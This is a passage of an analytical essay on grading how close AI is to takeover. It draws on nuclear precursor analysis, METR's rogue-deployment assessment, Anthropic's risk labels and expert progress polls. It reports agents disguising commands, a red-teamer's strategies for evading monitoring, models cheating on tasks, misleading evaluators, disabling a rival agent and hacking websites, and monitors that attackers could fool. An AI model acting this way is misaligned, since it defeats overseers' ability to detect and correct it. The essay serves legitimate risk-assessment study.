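2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. A simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event carried little risk.
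3. For the remaining events, the analyst adapts a computer model of the plant to match what happened. A pump that really failed counts as failed, and equipment that the event did not affect keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The analyst calculates the chance of core damage, considers whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the failures, and tests the assumptions that matter most.
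5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the result.

The computer model uses event trees. A tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Every route through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. Each branch has a probability, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities along each route and add up the results for the routes that end in damage. This is the calculation from the ten-step example, with a separate estimate for every step.

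If an event such as an emergency shutdown starts a sequence that could lead to core damage, the NRC calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event occurred. If equipment was faulty but no such event occurred, it calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, though some plants have a higher threshold for events that start a sequence. It is an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000.

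Grading events this way shows how misleading a simple count can be. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. In an unweighted count, those two would make up less than 3% of the total.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found leaking cracks in nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel. While repairing one of them, they discovered that corrosion had eaten a cavity through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the coolant. A lessons-learned document from the US Department of Energy, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the incident as a near miss and notes that the workers found the cavity by chance.

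NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined the damaged lid with two other faults. Debris could have blocked the sump, where the emergency pumps collect water once their storage tank is empty, and some of those pumps would probably have failed if the water contained debris. Since no accident had started, the NRC calculated how much the faults had raised the probability of core damage over the year before the discovery. The increase was about 0.6 percentage points, compared with a probability of about 0.006% over the same year for a plant without these faults.

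One route through the event tree accounts for most of this. The NRC put the chance of a large loss of coolant during the year at about 3%, the chance that the sump would then fail at 20%, and the chance that the crew would not recover it at 80%. Multiplying these gives about 0.5%.

Even these numbers involved a lot of judgement. To estimate the chance that the lid would burst, the analysts asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how long the damage had been developing, then simulated many possible histories. When they varied their assumptions about the combined faults, the result ranged from about 0.2% to 4%, although the NRC considered the highest cases unrealistic. All of these results are above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the grade is much more certain than the exact number.

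Davis-Besse also shows that different fractions can describe the same event. The corrosion cavity went almost all of the way through the lid, but in terms of probability the plant was 0.6% of the way to certain core damage. A third measure counts factors of ten in the probability. There are six between the threshold for a precursor, at 1 in 1,000,000, and certainty, and the Davis-Besse result covers 3.8 of them, or 63% of the way. An analyst could therefore truthfully say that Davis-Besse was "more than half of the way" to core damage while believing that core damage had been very unlikely.

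Most of the increase in danger on this last scale comes near the end. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC reported in 1982 that another fire like the one at the Browns Ferry plant would have a 39% chance of damaging the core if it disabled as much equipment. That is 93% of the way, measured in factors of ten. The 63% and 93% results measure slightly different things, but the difference between them corresponds to a roughly 65-fold rise in probability.

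### What an AI version would need

The NRC can place an event on a path because its engineers agree on the paths. They know what a reactor contains and which failures, in which order, would leave the core without cooling, and they agree on what counts as core damage. Nothing similar exists for AI takeover. On Cotra's path, agents first take over an AI company, so hidden agents in that company's computers are a large step. Someone who expects a system to behave perfectly until it suddenly seizes power would learn less from finding those agents.

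Reactor analysts also have decades of records on how often valves stick and generators fail to start, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI company overlooks a group of cooperating agents. Reactor parts don't behave differently when someone is watching, whereas some of the July agents disguised the commands they ran. A failure rate from one generation of monitoring might therefore be useless for the next generation of agents.

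Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. For years the NRC's models gave the sump a failure probability of 0.005% in every kind of accident. Later research put the probability after some large leaks at 60%, even without counting the extra debris at Davis-Besse. But the engineers could find the mistake because the figure was written down and referred to a particular part. A mistake in "more than 50%" is much harder to find because none of the quantities behind it are stated.

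EleutherAI, a research group, has tried to build one part of a takeover warning system. Its model divides the AI labour used to make future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work tends to produce successors that are harder for people to oversee. The model's main inputs are how well each kind of work reproduces itself, how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and how well developers detect and fix the problem. With the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. If accidents are half as common as assumed, it stays just under 10%, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk.

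The uncooperative share has a true zero and equal units, so fractions of it make sense. But EleutherAI says it chose the 10% line "somewhat arbitrarily". A share of 5% would be halfway to that line, a fifth of the way to the central estimate and a tenth of the way to a majority. The share is also hard to observe, since EleutherAI defines uncooperative behaviour as what better audits would later identify. In its simulations, every path that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly and looks almost the same from outside. Control is also lost gradually, without a single handover, so there are no separate steps to count. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to have a working warning system.

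### What rough fractions are good for

Expert judgements of how far we are along the path to AI takeover can be useful in the same way as pain ratings, if readers treat each judgement as one person's rating. When patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, one person's 7 may be another's 4, and a 6 doesn't mean exactly twice as much pain as a 3. But a doctor can still learn something when the same patient goes from 7 to 3 after taking a drug.

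These judgements can be used to rank events. A researcher who puts the July attack at 50% and a later incident at 30% is saying that the July attack worries her more, and other people can ask why. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* also lists ranking among the nuclear programme's purposes, although that programme ranks events by calculated probabilities. The ranking only works if the researcher has the same path in mind both times. If she stopped expecting a takeover to go through an AI company between the two judgements, her numbers measure progress along different paths.

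A fraction can also record surprise. Suppose Cotra had written down, before reading the transcripts, that the attack would be about 20% of the way to a takeover. Her later answer of "more than 50%" would then show that the evidence had changed her mind a lot, even if nobody else knew how much each percentage point represented. Without the earlier number, her list of mistaken expectations is a better record of her surprise, because other people can check each item. If researchers wrote down a number and their reasons before and after every serious incident, they could at least see how their own views had changed, and they would find it harder to claim afterwards that they had expected everything.

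Statisticians have long argued about how strictly to apply Stevens's categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that software designers use the categories to decide which analyses people should run, despite criticisms dating from when Stevens proposed them. An analyst who agrees might reasonably look for patterns in rough ratings that a strict reader of Stevens would leave alone. But the analyst would still need some reason to think the gaps were similar in size before concluding that more than half of the distance had been covered.

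The number shows that Cotra thinks the attack is closer to a takeover than to the cheating of six months earlier. Calling it "the most worrying incident so far" would rank the attack without implying a measurable scale, but would leave that comparison open. The comparison is also the part of the estimate with the least support, and it invites extrapolation. If six months covered half of the distance, readers may naturally conclude that six more will cover the rest, much as the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from experts' estimates of past progress in AI. That conclusion follows only if the units are equal and the pace is constant.

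Combining several people's fractions is riskier still. If five researchers say 10%, 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%, their mean is 46%, but 50% means something different to someone who counts steps than to someone who thinks in doublings. The median has the same problem, because sorting the answers assumes that they lie on one scale. Asking the five to rank the same list of incidents would avoid the problem, since they could agree or disagree about the order without sharing a unit.

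## Risk reports that grade closeness in words

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published three months before Cotra's post, assessed how close AI agents were to a rogue deployment inside an AI company, the first step on the path she later described. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies in early 2026 "plausibly" could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR can repeat the procedure behind this conclusion, and other people can criticise it, but because the conclusion is given in words, readers have to decide for themselves how likely "plausibly" is.

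### Who took part and what METR saw

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

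Most safety assessments examine one model when it is released. METR assessed whole companies instead. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which names Cotra and Wijk as the leaders of the research, this is useful because what an agent can get away with depends partly on the company's security, and because a company may use a powerful model internally for a long time without selling it.

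The companies kept some control over the result. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public, so an alarming result could have gone unpublished. They could also redact information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. One commenter concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But the agreements did not let any company veto the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

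### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

The evidence on means was mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. 80,000 Hours reports that he compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and that Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make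 as much money as possible, but it made none in any of its four runs.

The suggested motive for a rogue deployment is finishing a task. Companies train agents to complete tasks but usually limit their computing power, so an agent might take more. Agents did break rules to finish tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that the Frontier Risk Report documents 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

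On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that a skilled attacker could fool or disable it.

A rogue deployment needs all three, so a serious weakness in one can keep the whole grade low. In early 2026 the main weakness was in means, especially stealth and judgement. METR's verdict is more useful than Cotra's percentage in one respect, because readers can see from it which missing skills to watch. It also covers security, which her comparison of incidents left out.

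### What "small" and "robust" mean

The report's two adjectives stand for several abilities. The table combines 80,000 Hours' account of a small deployment with the limits that Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes from the report:

| | Within the agents' reach | Beyond the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Roughly the computing power that the agent's human user could access | "Significant scale", if they also had to hide it |
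| Hiding | Escaping the user's casual oversight | Escaping an active investigation by the company |
| Surviving | Days or at most weeks before detection, by Rein's estimate for Anthropic | Withstanding a high-priority effort to shut the deployment down |

The clearest step up would be for agents to do something in the right-hand column. But the scale is ordinal, and METR describes its ends better than its middle. If agents used ten employees' share of computing power and survived a routine audit, for example, their deployment would be more than small but less than highly robust, and two assessors could reasonably grade it differently.

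Robustness also depends on the defender. The same agents will find it harder to keep a deployment running if a company doubles its security staff, and easier if it gives agents wider permissions to save time. A change in the grade could therefore come from the agents, the company or both, and a second report would need to specify which. The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to grade because, although it involved hundreds of agents, OpenAI had started them itself.

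METR's verdict covers only rogue deployments. An agent could weaken human control less directly, for example by doing deliberately poor safety research or by tampering with the data that will train its successor. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists eight routes by which misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, including both of these as well as a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. There is a practical case for leaving out the indirect routes, because investigators can establish whether unauthorised agents are running on a company's computers but may never be able to distinguish sabotaged research from research that honestly failed. However, leaving them out means a company could get a reassuring grade while its agents undermined it in some other way.

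### A forecast that gained confidence

METR expected the grade to get worse, but worded the forecast differently in different places. In the passage that Futurism quotes, it wrote that the risk "could increase rapidly" and that it saw reasons to expect more robust deployments "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring". In the executive summary, it expected a substantial increase "in the coming months" and did not mention that condition. Its progress report said that more robust deployments "will become substantially more plausible".

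The introduction to 80,000 Hours' episode also drops "plausibly" from the main finding. It presents all three requirements for a minimal rogue deployment as already met, whereas METR found only that it could not dismiss the possibility. The transcript further down the same page keeps a hedge, describing what a model "might be able" to do.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By 20 November no second industry-wide report seems to have appeared, so it is not possible to say whether the grade has changed. METR has published narrower work instead:

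- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one company's argument from its internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data from the same company.
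- On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on public models.

The last of these makes a clean comparison with the spring harder. Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An assessor who can no longer find the upper limit of what agents can do will struggle to write "could not" again.

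### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic grades the risk from its own models with even fewer words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the label means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. This doesn't tell readers how small "very low" is, because "significant" is also a verbal grade.

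The labels since then have been:

| Date | Models | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
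| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

For months Anthropic reported increases in risk without changing the label. In its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, it called the risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", and thezvi quotes a similar phrase about Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. Someone who recorded only the label would have seen no change between October 2025 and July 2026, then a sudden jump in August.

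In July, Anthropic also graded Opus 5 by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) argued that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already graded "very low". This is a sensible way to grade a model quickly, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic graded the risk from Mythos 5 as "low". Fable 5 is the same underlying model with additional safeguards. So the new label applied partly to a model that Anthropic had already graded, although the August assessment also covered Model 2, which was somewhat more capable. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, nine days before the card that called Opus 5's risk "very low".

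Explanations of the change differ in emphasis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) stresses Mythos 5's behaviour in controlled tests, where it misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent competing for resources. According to thezvi, Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but the company had become less certain and chose "low" out of caution. These accounts are compatible, since incidents and odd test results are good reasons to be less certain. But a reader who sees "very low" become "low" will probably assume that the models became more dangerous, when the main change may have been in Anthropic's confidence.

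One correction shows how little separates "low" from "very low". The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Whoever checked the summary evidently saw nothing wrong with "low".

### Multiplying words

The August assessment gives its result in one word, but it is based on separate estimates for three kinds of misalignment. thezvi explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour with safeguards in place. The company considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do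 and by the share of that harm that the safeguards would fail to prevent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its claims in words, so a reader has to convert them to numbers before multiplying them. It calls severe unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, multiplying the chance of the misalignment by the unprevented share of the harm gives 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If another reader takes them to mean 10% and 55%, the result is 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5%. Both readings are reasonable, and the second produces a risk 15 times as high.

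The claims also depend on one another. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly get around the checks that Anthropic relies on. If this claim is false, the absence of other warning signs is much less reassuring, and thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts many of its other claims would then fail. The same problem arose in the ten-step example, where everything depended on whether agents could hide.

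thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice. The company ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and it found out only through a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. He also points out that Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could not have been "very low" anyway. A sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

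These objections are possible only because Anthropic wrote down its reasoning instead of giving a bare "low". Outside reviewers have used that reasoning to contest a grade. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR replied in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

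By November the disagreement was subtler. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". These judgements can both be right, because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious. Cotra, who had not worked on the underlying study of Anthropic, was less tentative in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy.

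METR can be more precise when a quantity has a unit. The same study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The range is wide, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. But "1.3 to 3 times" gives every reader the same numbers, while readers may disagree about how likely "plausible" means.

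### What Sherman Kent meant by "a serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem long before AI companies did. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, he and his colleagues issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

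Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they'd had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest about 80 to 20, so some of them thought an attack four times as likely as others did. Because the wording was vague, they had all agreed to it without discovering that they disagreed about the odds.

Kent proposed fixing the meanings of the main terms. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important matters whose odds analysts could not judge, and to stop people from attaching adjectives such as "serious" to it.

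METR's "plausibly" looks closer in meaning to Kent's "possible" than to his "probable". It seems to mean that METR had good reason to take small rogue deployments seriously and no good reason to rule them out. But some readers will take it to mean "more likely than not", and a company's lawyer may prefer to read it as "conceivably". METR could remove much of the confusion by saying whether the word expresses a probability.

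### Printing the numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a scheme much like Kent's. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms this way.

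In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to each term. Answers varied widely between people and tended to be less extreme than the IPCC intended. Even with the table, many fell outside the official ranges. Printing the range in the sentence brought answers closer to what the IPCC meant.

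Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson extended the work in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People again gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When numerical ranges appeared beside the words, people's answers matched the official definitions better, they distinguished more clearly between the terms, and readers of different languages agreed more. The pattern was stable across the samples, so the evidence for this simple remedy is unusually strong.

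The remedy will not transfer perfectly to AI risk reports. "Very unlikely" describes a probability, while "very low risk" combines a probability with an amount of harm, so readers can disagree about either. Readers also have different standards. A nuclear engineer used to the NRC's thresholds might reserve "very low" for risks below 1 in 1,000,000, while someone who has spent years hearing p(doom) estimates of 10 to 20% might call 1% very low. These figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and neither person can tell from Anthropic's label which is closer to what Anthropic meant.

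An assessor could publish a range even if it would be a guess, because a wide range can still support a single grade, as the NRC's did for Davis-Besse. If Anthropic believes "low" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year, printing that range would show readers how unsure it is and make a later change of label easier to interpret. If the company cannot give even a range that wide, readers should know that.

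Numbers matter less for METR's verdict than for Anthropic's, because people could test half of METR's, the claim about whether agents could hide a large deployment from an active investigation. A company could have a trusted team hide a group of agents on its own computers, tell the security staff to search, and record how long the search takes. It would be much harder to design an exercise that showed whether a risk was "low" or "very low".

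## Asking what share of the distance has been covered

A fractional-progress question asks people how much of the distance to a goal their field has covered, usually over a set number of years. Such questions date from about 2012 and are the oldest systematic way of judging how far along AI is. The goal has been human-level ability, which AI could reach without a takeover, so the answers are only indirect evidence about takeover. But they are old enough to compare with what happened next.

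### Hanson's poll

Robin Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, before he became an economist. In 2012 he returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI. In a blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked "how far have we come in last twenty years" compared with how far remained "to reach human level abilities". He guessed 5 to 10% of the distance, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few people he asked at the conference, who had been in the field for twenty years, roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

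Hanson kept asking until 2017, at workshops, after talks and at private events. He wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise pick out the areas that had turned out well. The *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), by the research group AI Impacts, tabulates the answers of about 15 experts. Most answers were between 5 and 10%. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for explanations humans can understand. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said computers had long ago passed human level in constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling.

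Of the nine experts who gave a view about speed, four saw acceleration, three saw none and two saw progress slowing down. All four who saw acceleration answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had begun only in the last two to five years.

This was a casual poll. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a sample chosen without objective criteria. Hanson had also published his own answer before most of the others gave theirs.

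### Constant speed and compounding

The long forecast comes from dividing the years elapsed by the share of the distance covered, assuming constant speed. If a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years and 180 remain. If it covers 5%, the whole takes 400 years and 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives Hanson's poll a median of 372 years from 2020, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies.

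The same answers imply much earlier dates if progress compounds. The table assumes that the speed has been doubling at regular intervals since the start of the 20 years and will go on doing so:

| Speed of progress | Years left after covering 10% in 20 years | Years left after covering 5% in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 180 | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 49 | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 30 | 39 |
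| Doubles every 5 years | 16 | 21 |

At constant speed, an answer of 5% puts the estimated date 200 years later than an answer of 10%. If the speed doubles every ten years, the difference is only about ten years. The estimated date therefore depends much more on acceleration than on the fraction, but Hanson's poll recorded only whether people had noticed any acceleration, not how much.

### The 2016 version

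AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) put a more careful version of the question to machine learning researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences. Respondents considered three levels of progress in their own area: (A) where it was when they started, (B) where it was at the time of the survey, and (C) where it would need to be for AI to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in the area. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there.

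AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human-level performance. For each remaining answer, it divided the years worked by the fraction of the distance covered in that time. If a researcher had seen 20% of the distance covered in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years, with 20 still to go. The median answer implied human-level performance in 2056, more than three centuries earlier than the date implied by Hanson's poll. Progress was accelerating, according to 67% of respondents.

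Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. When AI Impacts split its own sample by experience, much of the difference disappeared:

| Time in the field | Responses | Median implied years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

If progress were steady and everyone judged it accurately, experts' estimates would imply the same time remaining however long they had worked in the field. Suppose that in 1996 a field was 100 years from human level. In 2016, someone who had joined in 1996 would say the field had covered 20% of the distance since then. Someone who had joined in 2011, with 85 years to go, would say about 6%, or five of those 85 years. Both answers imply another 80 years.

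If progress accelerated, the newcomers had seen only the fast years, which would explain why their answers implied earlier dates. Katja Grace, who ran the survey with colleagues, suggested a psychological explanation in Filan's *10*, a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP. Newcomers to an exciting field may feel that their first year brought a lot of progress, while someone who has spent 20 years there may have learned that things take longer. Both explanations could be true, and eight veterans are too few to tell them apart.

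Another result is hard to explain by acceleration. Researchers who named machine learning as a whole as their area gave answers implying 32 years, while those who named something narrower, such as robotics, gave answers implying 44. If machine learning as a whole can reach human level only when its parts do, the first figure should be the larger one.

### Why fractions and stated dates disagreed

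Before the 2016 survey, the two ways of asking seemed to give very different answers. Asked directly, AI researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. Asked about past progress, they gave fractions that implied centuries. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, lists possible reasons:

- Hanson's small sample may have included too many slow subfields, or his conversational style may have encouraged people to agree with him.
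- People underestimate how long their own projects will take, and a direct question about dates may invite the same optimism. Extrapolating from past progress would then be more accurate.
- Researchers may have had reasons to expect acceleration that a question about the past did not capture.
- They may have expected a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without help from the slow ones.
- They may have thought of steady exponential growth as normal, and so reported no acceleration even though progress was compounding.
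- One or both questions may be so hard that the answers are meaningless.

According to AI Impacts, Hanson distrusts direct estimates of timescales because he thinks people are overconfident about abstract, distant things, and because rewording the question changes their answers. The second problem also affects estimates of the fraction of the distance covered, which varied with respondents' experience and how broadly they defined their area.

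In the 2016 survey, the direct forecast matched the date implied by the fractions, though partly by luck. AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 40 years away, in 2056. But respondents who first considered particular occupations put the full automation of human jobs 90 years away, and the veterans' fractions still implied 2162. Grace told Filan that the fraction results may have been left out of the main paper because acceleration made them hard to interpret.

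Hanson's choice of people and the acceleration of the 2010s probably explain most of the original gap. Optimism may have contributed, but if it were the main cause, the long forecasts should have been more accurate.

### How the slow forecasts look in 2026

These estimates have mostly aged badly. If progress continued at the same speed, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% for natural language processing implied human-level ability in 2093. Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% for language implied 2196, although he also reported a noticeable acceleration. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in an assessment that used a well-educated adult as its standard. Cardie may have had a harder standard in mind, but it seems unlikely that closing the remaining gap would take another 68 years.

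Of the demonstrations at the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges considered about 27% of its sentences true. He called this "actually pretty impressive", which it was by the standards of the time.

Direct forecasts about particular tasks were more accurate. The researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) expected AI to outperform humans at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The essay forecast was, if anything, too cautious. More recent forecasters have also been too cautious, over much shorter periods. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a January prediction of the longest software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked too conservative by early March.

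Hanson's respondents may still have been right about how far AI had come. It may have covered only 5 or 10% of the distance by 2012 and then sped up. Hanson's forecast was explicitly conditional on current rates, and the rates changed. The most useful answers in his poll turned out to be the few late reports of acceleration, which the division leaves out.

The 2056 date can't be checked yet, but forecasters who follow the field closely now expect important milestones much sooner. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work.

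### A score for human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single guess with a set of tests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system earns parts of that by passing tests of narrower skills. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

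GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics, ten for reading and writing, seven for reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The total score rose 30 points in roughly two and a half years and has 43 to go, so extrapolating from it as Hanson did gives AGI in about 2029. But GPT-4 also scored zero for memory, so extrapolating from memory alone would mean that AGI never arrives. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level, but a score of 100% requires every ability to reach that level, so the date depends on the slowest one.

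Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory and so have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system earn nine points for being fast even if it retains nothing between sessions.

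*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes changing how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system with 100% on one ability and 0% on another gets 50%. A geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives zero. Fourati calculates a range of means, from the ordinary average to ones harsher than the geometric mean, and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5 from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the paper the scores come from) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. If scores kept rising at the pace between these two models, AGI would arrive in about 2036 by Fourati's measure and 2029 by the ordinary average, although the test results are almost identical.

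Fourati's version also depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Counting its missing memory as 1% instead would give about 39%. Neither 57% nor 24% is therefore the true position, and the ten separate scores are more informative than either.

The score has an advantage over Hanson's question because other people can repeat the tests and dispute particular marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success by choosing the ones a system is good at. But it also notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. That makes the score a poor guide to takeover, which depends on what agents do unprompted.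 Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can defend its own existence as separate milestones, either of which could come before AGI.

### A percentage of a predicted speed

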